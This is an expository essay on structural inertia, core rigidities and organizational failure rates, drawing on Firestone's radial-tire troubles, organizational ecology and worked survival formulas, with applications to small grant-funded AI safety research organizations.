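# Structural inertia and core rigidities: why specialized organizations resist change, and what this predicts for small AI safety research organizations

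## What it means to say that an organization resists change

An organization has structural inertia when its most basic features change much more slowly than its environment. Sociologists developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s to explain why industries seem to change less because existing organizations reform than because old ones close and new ones are founded. Business strategy scholars later looked inside firms and arrived at a related idea, core rigidity, which is that the skills that make a company good at one kind of work can hinder it at the next. Both ideas apply to many kinds of specialized organizations, including small nonprofits that research artificial intelligence (AI) safety.

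The American tire maker Firestone is a well-documented case of resistance to change. It grew for years by supplying the big Detroit carmakers, and its managers knew long before the early 1970s that radial tires were coming. A radial tire has cords that run straight across it under a stiff belt, and it lasts longer than the older "bias" design. The French company Michelin was already selling radials with great success in Europe. Sull (1999), in *The Dynamics of Standing Still*, argues that Firestone's managers responded by speeding up the activities that had brought the company its past success. Firestone did develop a radial, but it kept its old production processes and plants, as Corinne Rakocy recounts in a summary of another article by Sull. It made the new tire, the Firestone 500, on modified equipment for the older type. This saved time and money but caused trouble for as long as the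 tire was in production, according to a case study cited in Knowledge at Wharton's *Firestone's Second Big Tire Blowout*. The steel belts rusted, and the recall that followed nearly destroyed the company and may have helped Japan's Bridgestone to buy it in 1988, according to Invention & Technology's *Getting It Wrong*.

### Core and peripheral features

Firestone constantly made smaller changes, such as releasing new tires, as its competitors did. But it was too slow to change part of what organizational researchers call its core. An organization's core is its stated goals, its form of authority and terms of membership, its main technology and skills, and whom it serves and draws resources from. Peripheral features, such as reporting lines or office structure, can change without calling into question what the organization is.

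The cost of a change is a poor guide to whether it is core or peripheral. A university can spend heavily on a new campus and remain the same university. If it stopped teaching and lived on contract research, which might cost very little, people would ask whether it was still a university. New products often cause confusion because most of them fit the existing machines and customers, but a few do not. The radial tire required different machinery and skills, even though it looked like just another new tire. One reading of the Firestone case is that the company treated a core change as a peripheral one.

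Much of an organization's core consists of routines, which are patterns of action that it can repeat without deciding on them afresh. At Firestone, every proposal for capital spending went to an Executive Committee, with a record of the department that made it and the amount requested. The board then generally accepted the committee's recommendations without discussion. According to Sull, this was because committee members made up a majority of the board, insiders dominated it, and Raymond Firestone chaired both bodies until 1973. Such a routine takes little time or effort while this year's proposals resemble last year's, but it has no obvious step at which anybody asks whether the company should still be making the same kind of tire.

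### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Organizations resist change" can mean that they seldom change their core, that they change it too slowly for their environment, or that changing it is dangerous. Writers often treat these claims as one, but each can be true without the others. Three imaginary radio stations illustrate this. A station's format (what it plays and for whom) is part of its core.

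A classical radio station has never changed its format, and its city's taste in music has not changed for forty years. Core change is rare at this station, but the station has not been slow to adapt, because it has had nothing to adapt to, and it might do well if its managers switched to jazz tomorrow.

A pop station in a livelier market overhauls its format every three years, which is often by most standards, but its listeners' tastes change every year. The station is always behind those tastes, even though each overhaul leaves it with more listeners than it would otherwise have had.

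The managers of a talk station change its programming as soon as their audience's interests change. Each time, half the old listeners and advertisers leave before new ones arrive, so after a few changes the station is likely to run out of money, even though it made each change on time.

Structural inertia, strictly speaking, means that an organization changes more slowly than its environment. An organization can therefore become inert without any change in itself, because its environment has started to change faster.

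Each claim needs its own evidence. To show that core change is rare, a researcher only has to count changes. Showing that it is too slow also requires measuring how fast the environment is changing, which is much harder. Showing that it is dangerous requires comparing organizations that changed their core with similar ones that did not. If core change often causes organizations to fail, those that survive for decades will mostly be ones that never tried it, so a historian who studies only survivors will underestimate how often organizations try.

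The practical advice also differs, because managers who are merely slow should hurry, while hurrying could destroy an organization for which the change itself is the danger. Firestone's recall can be read as harm from changing, since the company was racing to get its radial into production ahead of competitors, but it can equally be read as harm from changing too little, since the company made the tire on adapted versions of its old machines. A single case will rarely settle such a question. Better evidence comes from pairs of cases, such as Kodak and Fujifilm, which both faced the collapse of photographic film, and from studies of whole populations of organizations.

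### An organization's resistance and a person's

An organization resists change when the obstacles would remain even if the people running it were replaced by others with no attachment to its old projects. Such obstacles include machinery suited to only one product, employees with one set of skills, and customers who came for what the organization used to do. The sunk-cost fallacy, by contrast, is a habit of individuals, who often continue a project because of the money or years they have already put into it, even though they cannot recover them. That source of resistance can disappear when those people leave.

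By that test, the evidence from Firestone is mixed. Its managers could see the trouble. In March 1979 the head of its North American tire operations told the Executive Committee that he was not spending enough to keep the domestic business healthy, yet could hardly promise a satisfactory return on what he did spend. Riley, the chief executive before the restructuring, also had a personal stake in the outcome, since he owned more than three times as many shares as John Nevin, the successor who carried it out. Sull traces the constraint to shared ways of seeing the business, shared values, established processes, and long-standing relationships with customers and employees, none of which belonged to a single manager. Still, the restructuring came only after Nevin, an outsider, was appointed at the end of 1979. Some of the resistance must therefore have come from the long-serving executives as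 a group, if not from any one of them.

### Selection, adaptation and the failure rate

Suppose a country has a hundred tire makers, all producing bias tires, and twenty years later it has a hundred, all producing radials. The old companies may have retooled, or they may have closed while newcomers built radial plants. A population of organizations changes by adaptation when existing organizations alter themselves, and by selection when some close and people found others. Both processes can produce the same totals, so distinguishing them requires the histories of individual organizations.

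Both were at work in the actual American tire industry. Sull cites two counts of the peak number of producers, 178 in 1920 and 274 in 1922, and most of those companies were gone long before the radial arrived. After *Consumer Reports* endorsed radials in 1968, American carmakers demanded them and the tire makers had to respond. *Managerial Commitments and Technological Change in the US Tire Industry* (Sull, Tedlow and Rosenbloom, 1997) examines how the five largest producers did so. The companies tried to adapt, investing heavily in radials even though the new technology threatened to make their manufacturing skills worthless and the financial prospects were poor. Even so, only Goodyear remains of the five giants of the 1930s, as Andy Boyd of the University of Houston notes, though the other brands lived on for a time under new owners.

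Organizational ecology is the branch of sociology that studies populations of organizations. *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (Singh and Lumsden, 1990) describes the field's classical position, which is that organizations face strong pressures toward inertia once founded, so populations change largely through foundings and closings. Individual organizations can still change under this view, but their changes account for little of the change in the population as a whole. When Singh and Lumsden wrote, ecologists had published many studies of how organizations die but were only beginning to publish on how they change, so the claim was much stronger than the direct evidence for it.

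Organizational ecologists measure closings with the failure rate, also called the hazard or death rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an existing organization closes. If 200 research institutes exist on January 1 and 20 close during the year, the failure rate is 20 divided by 200, or 0.10 a year. If 18 of the remaining 180 close the following year, the rate is still 0.10, even though fewer institutes closed.

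The same arithmetic makes the claim about danger testable. Suppose 40 of the original 200 institutes had just changed a core feature, and 8 of the first year's 20 closures came from this group. Their failure rate is 8 in 40, or 0.20, which is well over twice the rate of 12 in 160, or 0.075, for the rest. This difference alone does not show that the change caused the extra closures, because an institute already in trouble has more reason to try something new.

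### The small AI safety research organization

A mission-built research organization is a small organization founded and funded to pursue one stated purpose, usually through one research agenda. In AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, such organizations typically employ a handful to a few dozen people and live on grants. A few funders supply most of the money. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts the largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), at $409 million in 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a vehicle for the investor Jaan Tallinn's giving, at $35 million. Some organizations have several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters, including Coefficient Giving. Others start with one. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*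 explains that the new organization, led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, began with that grant as its only funding and with the premise that AI systems can now automate much of the research on aligning AI. The goal of such an organization, its staff's skills and its funder's reason for paying all depend on one idea, in a field where the systems under study change within months. When that idea becomes outdated, someone has to decide whether to spend money on redirecting the organization (adaptation) or on having other people start a new one (selection). Coefficient Giving backed new organizations in September 2026 with a call for founders that offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Some cases are harder to classify. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026, now more than ever* (2026) reports that Timaeus, which began in 2023 with $143,000 in grants, later merged with Resolution, and a researcher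 computing failure rates would have to decide whether that counts as a closure.

### A short history of the field

This line of research starts with Arthur Stinchcombe's 1965 essay on why new organizations fail more often than old ones. In Singh and Lumsden's summary, Stinchcombe pointed to the unfamiliar roles that members of a new organization must learn and to established rivals whose clients already know them. In 1977, Michael Hannan and John Freeman's *The Population Ecology of Organizations* offered competition and selection as an alternative to the prevailing view that organizations adapt. It took strong inertia more or less as given. In 1984 Hannan and Freeman derived inertia instead, arguing that selection favors reliable and accountable organizations and that the same qualities make an organization hard to change. A year later, Michael Tushman and Elaine Romanelli described how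 individual organizations go through long stable periods broken by short, organization-wide upheavals, a pattern now called punctuated equilibrium. Strategy researchers focused on skills. In a 1992 study of product development projects, Dorothy Leonard-Barton introduced the term "core rigidities" for valued capabilities that get in the way of new work. In 1997, David Teece, Gary Pisano and Amy Shuen proposed that some firms have "dynamic capabilities", a practised ability to change their own resources and routines, which would mean that organizations can learn to make core changes.

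## Structural inertia as a product of selection

In 1977, Hannan and Freeman took inertia as given and attributed it to causes both inside and outside the organization. The internal causes included money sunk in plant and specialized staff, internal politics, and precedents that members had come to regard as right. The external ones included legal barriers to entering or leaving a market. These causes explained why any one organization would find change hard, but not why inertia is so common, when one might expect flexible rivals to have driven inert organizations out.

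Hannan and Freeman offered an explanation seven years later, in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984). They argued that selection favors organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Both qualities require a structure that members reproduce day after day, and a structure that people reproduce easily is hard to change. Selection therefore favors organizations that are hard to change. Their inertia is a byproduct of the reliability and accountability that clients, members and funders want.

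Selection could make inertia more common among organizations even if each one stayed as flexible as it was at the start. Suppose that out of a hundred organizations, fifty rarely change and fail at a rate of 5 percent a year, while the other fifty change often and fail at 15 percent a year. After ten years, about 30 of the first group and 10 of the second remain, so the share of organizations that rarely change has risen from a half to three-quarters.

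### Why selection would favor reliable and accountable organizations

Hannan and Freeman call an organization reliable when the quality and timing of its work vary little. They suggest that people who face an uncertain future may value reliability more than efficiency. For example, a clinic might prefer a laboratory that returns every blood test in two days to a cheaper one that usually takes a day but occasionally takes ten.

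An organization is accountable if it can document how it has used its resources and reconstruct the decisions and rules behind an outcome. The account need not be true, as long as it is consistent and shows that proper procedures existed. Hannan and Freeman give the example of public accountancy, which arose in the United States because British investors in American railroads wanted assurance that managers were handling their money properly. Hannan and Freeman expect checks on accountability to be especially intense while founders are still looking for their first members and money.

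They also expect the pressure for accountability to be strongest when the product is symbolic or consists largely of information, as in education, government and professional services; when the work carries substantial risk, as in medicine; when employees or clients typically stay for a long time; and when the organization's purposes are highly political. One likely reason is that outsiders cannot easily judge a degree or a diagnosis by inspecting it, so they inspect the procedures instead.

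These are mostly not commercial fields. Understanding Society's *how organizations adapt* (2017) objects that the market is a poor selection mechanism for government agencies, legislatures and nonprofits, because it selects for profitability and efficiency and these bodies are largely outside it. That would be decisive if Hannan and Freeman's premise were that selection favors efficiency, but their premise is that it favors reliability and accountability. A foundation selects for accountability when it stops renewing its grants to a charity with muddled accounts. The objection has more force where a single patron will cover an organization's losses for years, because selection there is weak and the argument gives little reason to expect it to produce inertia.

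Selection also acts only on organizations' current performance. Levinthal and Posen (2007), in *Myopia of Selection*, compare this to removing the weakest people at each age, which would also remove slow developers who might have become the strongest adults. They simulated organizations that try to improve by trial and error, each with a fixed search strategy. Selection removed poor performers while the search was still going on, and the researchers judged selection by the performance that organizations later reached. Unlike Hannan and Freeman, they did not assume any link between reliability and survival. Selection made fewer mistakes among organizations with steady performance, because their present results were a better guide to future ones. They also argue that steadiness alone can allow a population with worse long-run performance to dominate the survivors.

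This is compatible with the premise, because Hannan and Freeman's argument requires only that reliable organizations last longer. But it counts against the further assumption, which readers may be tempted to make, that the organizations that last are better.

Reydon and Scholz doubt that Darwinian principles apply to populations of organizations. Dollimore agrees that ecologists treat each type of organization as if it had a fixed essence, but replies that such populations can still be Darwinian if researchers properly specify how traits are inherited. The arithmetic above does not depend on who is right, because steady organizations become more common among the survivors by outlasting the others. Inheritance matters over longer periods, because founders who copy the survivors will strengthen this effect, while founders who keep starting restless organizations in the same numbers as before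 will partly offset it.

Hannan and Freeman qualified this premise. They wrote that in a field so turbulent that selection keeps favoring different traits, no clear trend may emerge, and organizations that can seize new opportunities quickly may have the advantage. They presumed that this ability competes with the ability to perform reliably and accountably.

### Why reliability would need a structure that repeats

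A group of strangers might produce one good issue of a newspaper. To produce one every morning, even when someone is off sick, they need deadlines, a chain of command and a way to train newcomers, all of which must stay much the same from day to day. Accountability also requires continuity, since an editor who defends a decision by citing a rule has to show that the rule already existed. Hannan and Freeman describe two ways to get this continuity. An organization can standardize its routines, or its members can come to take its purposes and lines of authority for granted, so that nobody has to keep defending them.

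Research on organizations that do dangerous work with few accidents seems to contradict the structural inertia argument. Earlier researchers had attributed these safety records to structure, but Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, attributed them to how people pay attention and think together. On this view, people have to achieve reliability again and again. Kathleen Sutcliffe's chapter in *Organizing for Reliability* develops the same idea as "mindful organizing", a changing pattern of action that helps people sense and manage messy problems sooner. According to a list adapted from Weick and Sutcliffe in a document from the Finnish transport agency Traficom, reliable systems loosen their hierarchies when the pace picks up and let whoever has the expertise make decisions.

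Hannan and Freeman had already considered organizations that change shape in this way. Armies have a peacetime structure and a wartime one, and labor unions mobilize for strikes and then go back to ordinary bargaining. Such organizations have several sets of routines and switch between them fairly mechanically. Hannan and Freeman still consider them inert, because both the routines and the rules for switching stay the same. A control room where authority passes to the best-informed engineer during an alarm fits this description, provided it passes the same way at every alarm.

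Weick and Sutcliffe's list includes improvisation, the ability to act without knowing in advance what will happen, and a structure can prepare people for that only up to a point. The premise is therefore more convincing for familiar work and known emergencies than for organizations whose reliability lies in handling surprises.

### Why a structure that repeats would be hard to change

Both ways of achieving continuity also create resistance. Standard routines leave an organization with skills and equipment that suit those routines and may suit little else. Members rarely examine purposes they take for granted, and in time they may come to value the organization for its own sake. Hannan and Freeman argue that redesigning it then becomes a moral issue as well as a technical one. In organizations built on moral commitment, they expect attempts at redesign to provoke bursts of collective opposition.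 Many members of a pacifist society, for example, would regard a decision to take money from arms makers as a betrayal. Hannan and Freeman add that even unsuccessful opposition delays change considerably.

The premise that easily repeated structures are hard to change seems to hold only for changes that existing routines cannot carry out. Changes that those routines can carry out may be very easy. Fast-food chains reproduce their structure more exactly than most organizations, which seems to make it easier for head office to change the menu in thousands of restaurants by sending out new instructions. But a new sandwich is a peripheral change that leaves the kitchens, the training and the manual largely as they were. If the chain decided to employ skilled chefs who wrote their own menus, all three would obstruct the change.

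### Speed relative to the environment

Inertia is relative to how fast the environment changes, so the same organization can be inert in one field and not in another. Hannan and Freeman's example is the semiconductor industry, where technology had changed very fast over the previous twenty years. Firms that would have seemed remarkably flexible in other industries could not reorganize quickly enough to keep up.

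They thought the worst outcome for a firm was to keep reorganizing and always finish too late, because it would bear the burden of constant change without ever fitting the conditions it meets.

They also compared reorganizing an existing organization with founding a new one. Where founding is cheap and quick, outsiders may be able to build an organization suited to a new opportunity before any existing one can reorganize. An old organization can then lose to newcomers even if it is changing as fast as it can.

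Under the relative definition, the main conclusion is that selection favors organizations that lag behind their environment, which sounds odd. Hannan and Freeman's explanation is that reorganizing is itself risky. An organization in the middle of a change loses some of the reliability that kept it alive, while a poor fit with the environment may take years to cause serious harm. For many organizations, not changing could therefore be less dangerous, at least for a while. The main evidence on how often this is true comes from population studies of failure rates.

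### Which features are hardest to change

The theory applies only to core features, which Hannan and Freeman rank roughly by how strongly they are constrained. *Cascading Organizational Change* (Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, 2003) quotes the ranking, which runs from stated goals, the most constrained, to marketing strategy, the least. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Core feature, hardest to change first | What it includes | A change at an imaginary university |
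|---|---|---|
| Stated goals | The purposes for which people grant the organization legitimacy and resources | It gives up teaching for contract research |
| Form of authority | How people exercise authority, and what members give and get | Professional managers replace self-government by the faculty |
| Core technology | Equipment, infrastructure and members' skills | Recorded courses replace seminars |
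| Marketing strategy | The clients it serves and the ways it attracts resources | It recruits working adults instead of school leavers |

Goals come first because an organization uses them to raise its other resources. Donors, staff and students all joined on the understanding that the university would teach, so changing that goal reopens its agreements with all of them, while a change in recruitment reopens far fewer.

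Hannan and Freeman's own example was also a university. Its textbooks change constantly in response to new knowledge and new students, but replacing a liberal arts curriculum with vocational training would be extremely difficult, because the curriculum represents the university's identity and underlies how it divides resources among its parts. A professor of Greek, for example, can easily adopt a new grammar textbook but has no obvious place in a school of accounting. Hannan and Freeman thought reporting lines were easier to change, because altering them arouses little moral or political opposition.

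In 2003 Hannan, writing with Pólos and Carroll, called restricting the core to four fixed features unfounded. Scholars who tested the theory had not kept to those four anyway, and had counted a very wide variety of features as core. Hannan and colleagues thought the 1984 remark about the university's identity was a better guide than the list. They also dropped the assumption that formal structure is easy to change, and proposed that a change's importance depends on how many further changes it forces.

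### Complexity and cascades

Hannan and Freeman's 1984 theorem that complexity makes reorganization more likely to kill an organization already contained the idea that one change forces others. Departments in a complex organization depend on one another, so adjusting one requires adjusting others, and reorganization takes longer than in a simple organization, where each department can adjust without disturbing the rest. Hannan and Freeman assumed that the danger grows as a reorganization continues, and Hannan and colleagues later set out to derive this.

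Their model treats an organization as a set of units, some of which set rules that bind others. When one unit changes its rules, a unit below it may find that its current practice violates them. It then adjusts, which may put another unit in violation. The cascade ends when every unit complies again. Everyone may have forgotten some of the rules because the conditions that trigger them have not arisen for years. For example, a shop that starts opening on Sundays might discover that an old clause in its lease forbids it.

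After General Motors adopted a decentralized structure in 1920, it went through a cascade of further changes. Alfred Sloan, who later ran the company, recalled that no one could have deduced from the plan which matters would stay with the divisions and which headquarters would coordinate. The company then had to change its product policy, coordination and finance to bring practice into line with the new structure.

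Two quantities determine the expected cost. Intricacy measures how interlinked the units are, and viscosity is the average time that a unit needs to correct a violation. To calculate intricacy, let *p* be the probability that a change in one unit causes a violation in a unit directly below it. The centrality of a unit is the number of violations that a change there can be expected to cause, counting indirect ones:

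centrality = *p* × (one-step paths down from the unit) + *p*² × (two-step paths) + *p*³ × (three-step paths), and so on.

Intricacy is the average centrality of an organization's units. A unit's centrality times the viscosity is the expected time spent reorganizing after a change in that unit, summed across all the units affected. If the change is equally likely to start in any unit, the expected time is intricacy times viscosity.

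An imaginary magazine has three units: editorial, production and sales. Editorial sets rules for the other two, and production also sets rules for sales. A change in one unit has a 0.5 chance (*p*) of upsetting each unit it sets rules for, and each violation takes four weeks to resolve (the viscosity). If editorial switches from monthly to weekly publication, the new schedule has a 0.5 chance of upsetting production and a 0.5 chance of upsetting sales directly. There is also a 0.25 chance that it upsets production and that production's adjustment then upsets sales. The expected number of violations is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25, or five weeks of reorganizing. Simpler arrangements of the same units give lower figures.

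| Arrangement | Expected violations if editorial starts | Expected weeks if editorial starts | Intricacy | Expected weeks if any unit may start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial binds production and sales separately | 1.00 | 4.0 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Editorial binds production, which binds sales | 0.75 | 3.0 | 0.42 | 1.7 |
| Editorial binds both, and production binds sales | 1.25 | 5.0 | 0.58 | 2.3 |

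Under the article's formula, the top unit of a flat hierarchy is more central than the top unit of a chain whenever *p* is below one, as the first two rows show. Hannan and colleagues mistakenly write the opposite. The chain does have greater intricacy, as their intuition suggests, because its middle unit can also start a cascade.

Reorganization takes much longer when links are tighter and units are slower. If *p* rises to 0.9 and each correction takes eight weeks, a change by editorial in the most tangled arrangement causes an average of 2.61 violations and about 21 weeks of reorganizing, four times as long as before. The magazine's editors may have expected the same small change in both cases.

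Reorganizing can lead to failure because people who are busy with it neglect customers and new business. Suppose each unit receives two opportunities a week, and reorganizing raises its chance of missing each one by 30 percentage points. The magazine then misses three more opportunities with five weeks of reorganizing, and about twelve and a half more with 21 weeks. Missing opportunities slows the growth of an organization's resources, and organizations with fewer resources fail at higher rates. A change therefore raises the risk of failure more in an organization with greater intricacy and viscosity.

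In the model, this total is separate from the time between the first change and the last, which helps explain the fast-food chain. A new instruction may require adjustments in a thousand restaurants, and the total will be large, but changes in one restaurant do not constrain the others, and all of them can adjust in the same week. A research hospital with far fewer departments could take much longer to finish.

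The result depends partly on the model's assumptions. Hannan and colleagues assume that reorganizing units miss more opportunities and that having fewer resources raises the failure rate. They leave out any benefits of the new arrangement, and they set aside politics, identity and learning to isolate the structural part of the problem. To explain how General Motors came to dominate its industry after its reorganization, they suggest that its rivals were probably suffering from reorganizations of their own while the car market grew enormously. This is plausible but hard to test on one company. The model also implies that the failure rate should climb throughout a reorganization, whereas most population studies find a jump at the first change and then a decline. Hannan and colleagues suspect that those studies find this pattern because they record one change and miss the rest of the cascade.

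### Constant change that leaders do not control

In *Footnotes to Organizational Change* (1981), the organization theorist James March argued that organizations change continually, easily and routinely, but that leaders cannot change them however they like. A manager who orders a new procedure will usually get some change, but it will seldom be exactly what the manager intended.

Hannan and Freeman used this observation to support selection. For a population to adapt, its organizations must change in ways that suit future conditions. If the results of change are only loosely related to what leaders intend, or if leaders cannot foresee what the environment will require, then changes are close to random in their future value. Some will help and others will do harm, and the population will come to match its environment mostly through the closing of existing organizations and the founding of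 new ones.

The cascade model partly reconciles the two positions. In the model, issuing a directive is easy, as March would expect. The directive then leads to a series of local repairs, in which people in each unit adopt the first simple adjustment they find that removes the violation they face. Nobody chooses the final arrangement, and by the time anyone sees it, reversing the change may be impossible.

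But Hannan and Freeman's reply to March protects only part of their theory. Selection could shape a population whose members drift at random, but those members would lack the stable structures that the argument from reliability to inertia requires. Both views can be right if the constant change March described mostly affects peripheral features, while goals, authority and technology stay the same. If core features drift just as freely, selection may still matter a great deal, but it cannot favor inertia for the reason Hannan and Freeman gave.

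## Why new and small organizations fail more often

If selection favors organizations with stable, repeatable structures, it should be hardest on new ones, which have not had time to build such structures. Most population studies have found that young organizations fail at higher rates than old ones (the liability of newness) and small organizations at higher rates than large ones (the liability of smallness). Hannan and Freeman argued that an organization that rebuilds its core becomes partly new again, which would expose it to some of the liability of newness.

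### What new organizations lack

Stinchcombe wrote in a 1965 essay, quoted in Hudson's *Liability of Newness*, that inventing roles for members and fitting them together has "high costs in time, worry, conflict, and temporary inefficiency". New types of organization have more of these problems. A new restaurant can hire experienced cooks and waiters, but the founders of the first hospices could not hire anyone who had run one.

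The members of a new organization are also often strangers, so they must rely on one another before they know who is reliable. At the same time, they are trying to win clients from established rivals.

Hannan and Freeman added that organizations reproduce their structures more easily as they age. As Singh and Lumsden explain, members learn to coordinate their work, while outsiders come to accept the organization and build ties with it. On this account, the same process makes an aging organization less likely to fail and harder to change.

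### What small organizations lack

In 1986 Howard Aldrich and Ellen Auster gave reasons why small organizations are fragile at any age. They have trouble raising capital because they have little collateral. Complying with regulation takes a larger share of their resources. A rule that requires one person's full time uses a fifth of a staff of five but only a five-hundredth of a staff of 500. They also compete for recruits with large employers, which can offer more job security and longer careers.

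The liabilities of newness and smallness are hard to separate in data, because most new organizations are small and those that close early don't have time to grow. A researcher needs enough small old organizations and large new ones to compare, and large new ones are rare. *Establishment Exits in Germany* (2012) found both effects in comprehensive West German data for 1975 to 2006. The risk of closing fell with size and was substantially higher for workplaces no more than five years old.

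Part of the link between small size and failure may exist because many organizations shrink before they close. Measuring size when an organization starts avoids this problem. Wagner (1994) did so for small firms that entered German manufacturing between 1979 and 1982, followed them until 1990, and found no clear link between starting size and survival. But all of these firms were small, so we can't learn much from them about the advantage of being large.

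Nonprofits with paid staff sometimes fail more often than those run by volunteers. *Resource Mobilization and Organizational Mortality in the North Carolina Environmental Movement, 2003-2009* (Kim, 2012) cites an earlier study by Edwards and Marullo in which small local peace groups with moderate professional staffing were more likely to die than groups run entirely by volunteers. Kim's own study of environmental groups found that the predictors of disbanding differed strikingly between volunteer-run and staffed groups. One plausible reason is that a volunteer group can survive a year without income, while a group with three employees has to pay them every month.

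### How the failure rate falls with age

A simple formula describes the liability of newness:

failure rate at age *t* = *a* + *b* · exp(−*c* · *t*)

Here *a* is the failure rate that an old organization settles to, *b* is the extra risk at birth, and *c* controls how fast that extra risk fades. With invented values of *a* = 0.05, *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.5, and age in years, the failure rate starts at 0.30 a year, falls to 0.14 by age two and reaches 0.06 by age six.

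To get the chance of surviving for a period, add up the failure rate over that period and take exp(−total). From age *s* to age *s* + *n*, the total is

*a* · *n* + (*b*/*c*) · [exp(−*c* · *s*) − exp(−*c* · (*s* + *n*))].

The invented numbers give survival chances close to those of American businesses. *Small Business Failure Rates in 2024* (Van Dyke, 2025) gives official survival figures for one, five and ten years, and *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years* (Rim, 2025) gives approximate figures for twenty and thirty years. The last column of the table describes an imaginary population in which no organization becomes less likely to fail as it ages.

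| Years after opening | American businesses still open | Formula | Population without aging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 78% | 79% |
| 5 | 50.6% | 49% | 49% |
| 10 | 34.7% | 37% | 36% |
| 20 | about 20% | 22% | 22% |
| 30 | about 13% | 14% | 13% |

The five-year survival rate has changed little recently. Axios (2025) reported that 51.6 percent of businesses that opened in the year to March 2019 were still open in March 2024. Of the 569,419 establishments that opened in March 1994, 20.4 percent closed within a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018). Over the next 22 years, the survivors closed at a lower average rate of about 6.5 percent a year.

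These statistics count establishments, which are usually single locations, as Grimoldby (2026) explains in *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments*. A new branch of an old supermarket chain counts as new, even though it starts with the chain's routines, money and name. The statistics therefore probably understate the risk of being new for independent organizations.

The last column is for a population in which 60 percent of organizations are sturdy, with a failure rate of 0.05 a year, and 40 percent are fragile, with a rate of 0.6 a year. Neither rate changes with age, but the population's overall failure rate falls because the fragile organizations tend to close first. The resulting survival figures are almost the same as the formula's, so a falling failure rate in a population is weak evidence that organizations learn, build trust or win acceptance as they age.

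Singh and Lumsden report that Hannan allowed for hidden differences of this kind in a 1988 analysis and still found that failure rates fell with age. Sorting is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although such analyses depend on assumptions about how the hidden differences are distributed.

### Adolescence and obsolescence

Some researchers have found that the failure rate rises at first, peaks and then declines, a pattern they call the liability of adolescence. The usual explanation is that new organizations have a honeymoon period. Founders with a year's money can keep going for a year even if nobody wants what they offer, and they are unlikely to give up in the first month. *Survival of Newly Founded Businesses* found that this pattern fitted new establishments fairly well in every industry it covered, and Wagner also found that failure rates tended to rise in the first years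 and then fall.

The honeymoon may partly result from when researchers start counting. In *"The liability of newness" revisited*, Yang and Aldrich (2017) studied 1,030 American start-ups, dating each from its founders' first step toward creating a business. The monthly failure rate was highest at the start, at 0.031, and fell steadily to 0.015 by the fortieth month. Studies that rely on business registers miss many of these early failures, because founders often give up before they register. In an earlier study of firms registered in Munich, the failure rate did peak in adolescence, but at only 0.018 a month.

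Yang and Aldrich count an abandoned plan as a failed organization, so their result may not apply to organizations that already have staff and an office. Official American data date an establishment from the first quarter in which it has employees. Knaup found in *Characteristics of Survival* that 13 percent of the establishments that opened in the second quarter of 1998 were gone within six months. First-year losses are typically around 20 percent, so there is little sign of a honeymoon period among American businesses in general. Organizations that begin with a large grant could still have one.

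The failure rate may also rise in old age, a pattern called the liability of obsolescence. Andrew Henderson's 1999 article on age and failure lists it alongside the liabilities of newness and adolescence, in an opening that Sekiguchi (2007) reproduces in *Age dependence*. This pattern follows from structural inertia, because founders design an organization for the conditions of their day. If those conditions change while its core stays the same, the organization fits them less well each year. As an organization ages, inertia can therefore lower its risk of failure by making it more reliable, but also raise that risk by leaving it out of date.

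*Establishment Exits in Germany* also found a liability of aging, with exit rates falling to a minimum and then rising. The American figures show no obvious sign of this, since they imply that about 5 percent of establishments close each year in their second decade and 4 percent in their third. But the figures are rounded, and the steady loss of weaker establishments could hide a rising risk among the rest.

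### Setting the clock back

Hannan and Freeman argued in 1984 that a deep reorganization raises an organization's failure rate toward that of a new organization. Its members have to learn new roles and come to trust new colleagues, and it may need new clients. They also assumed that the failure rate rises the longer the reorganization lasts, an assumption the later cascade model was meant to derive.

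With the invented numbers, a six-year-old organization that stays as it is has a 76 percent chance of surviving five more years. If a reorganization resets its failure rate to that of a new organization, the chance falls to 49 percent. This assumes that the reorganization is instantaneous. If the failure rate stayed at 0.30 for a year before it began to fall, the chance would be 39 percent, and if the rate rose during that year, the chance would be even lower.

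Staying put is also risky if the environment is changing. Suppose it would raise *a*, the long-run failure rate, while reorganizing would keep *a* at 0.05. Over five years, the failure rate adds up to 0.709 for the organization that reorganizes and 5*a* + 0.023 for the one that stays put. These totals are equal when *a* is about 0.137, so reorganizing improves the chance of survival only if staying put would raise *a* above that level, nearly three times its starting value.

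The threshold falls from about 0.20 when the organization looks two years ahead to about 0.10 when it looks ten years ahead, because the harm from a reset comes early while the harm from a poor fit continues every year. A board with two years of funding could therefore reasonably reject a change that a board with an endowment should accept.

If a reorganized organization has the same risk of failure as a two-year-old organization instead of a new one, its chance of surviving five years is 66 percent and the threshold falls to about 0.08.

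However, this calculation assumes that an organization's own risk of failure falls with age and that reorganizing raises it again, which may not be true. In the population without aging, a six-year-old organization also has a 76 percent chance of surviving five more years, but only because it is almost certainly one of the sturdy ones. Reorganizing would be dangerous only if it damaged whatever made the organization sturdy. Both accounts fit the same survival figures and differ only in what they predict after a change.

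### Acceptance by outsiders

How far a reorganization returns an organization to the higher failure risk of a new one should depend on which of Stinchcombe's reasons matters most. An organization that changes its internal roles can still keep its reputation. Singh, Tucker and House (1986), in *Organizational Legitimacy and the Liability of Newness*, compared internal and external explanations in a population of voluntary social service organizations and found more support for the external one. Organizations had significantly lower death rates if they obtained a listing in a community directory or a charitable registration number, or if they began with a large board. Most internal changes had no relation to death rates, except that a change of chief executive lowered them.

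Sounder organizations may have been more likely to get a directory listing, and a charity number can help with fundraising as well as reputation. Board size at birth is less likely to reflect an organization's earlier soundness, since it has no record yet, although able founders may also attract larger boards. The finding about internal changes counts against the idea that any reorganization makes an organization new again. It fits better with a narrower version, in which this happens mainly when a change makes outsiders less accepting of the organization.

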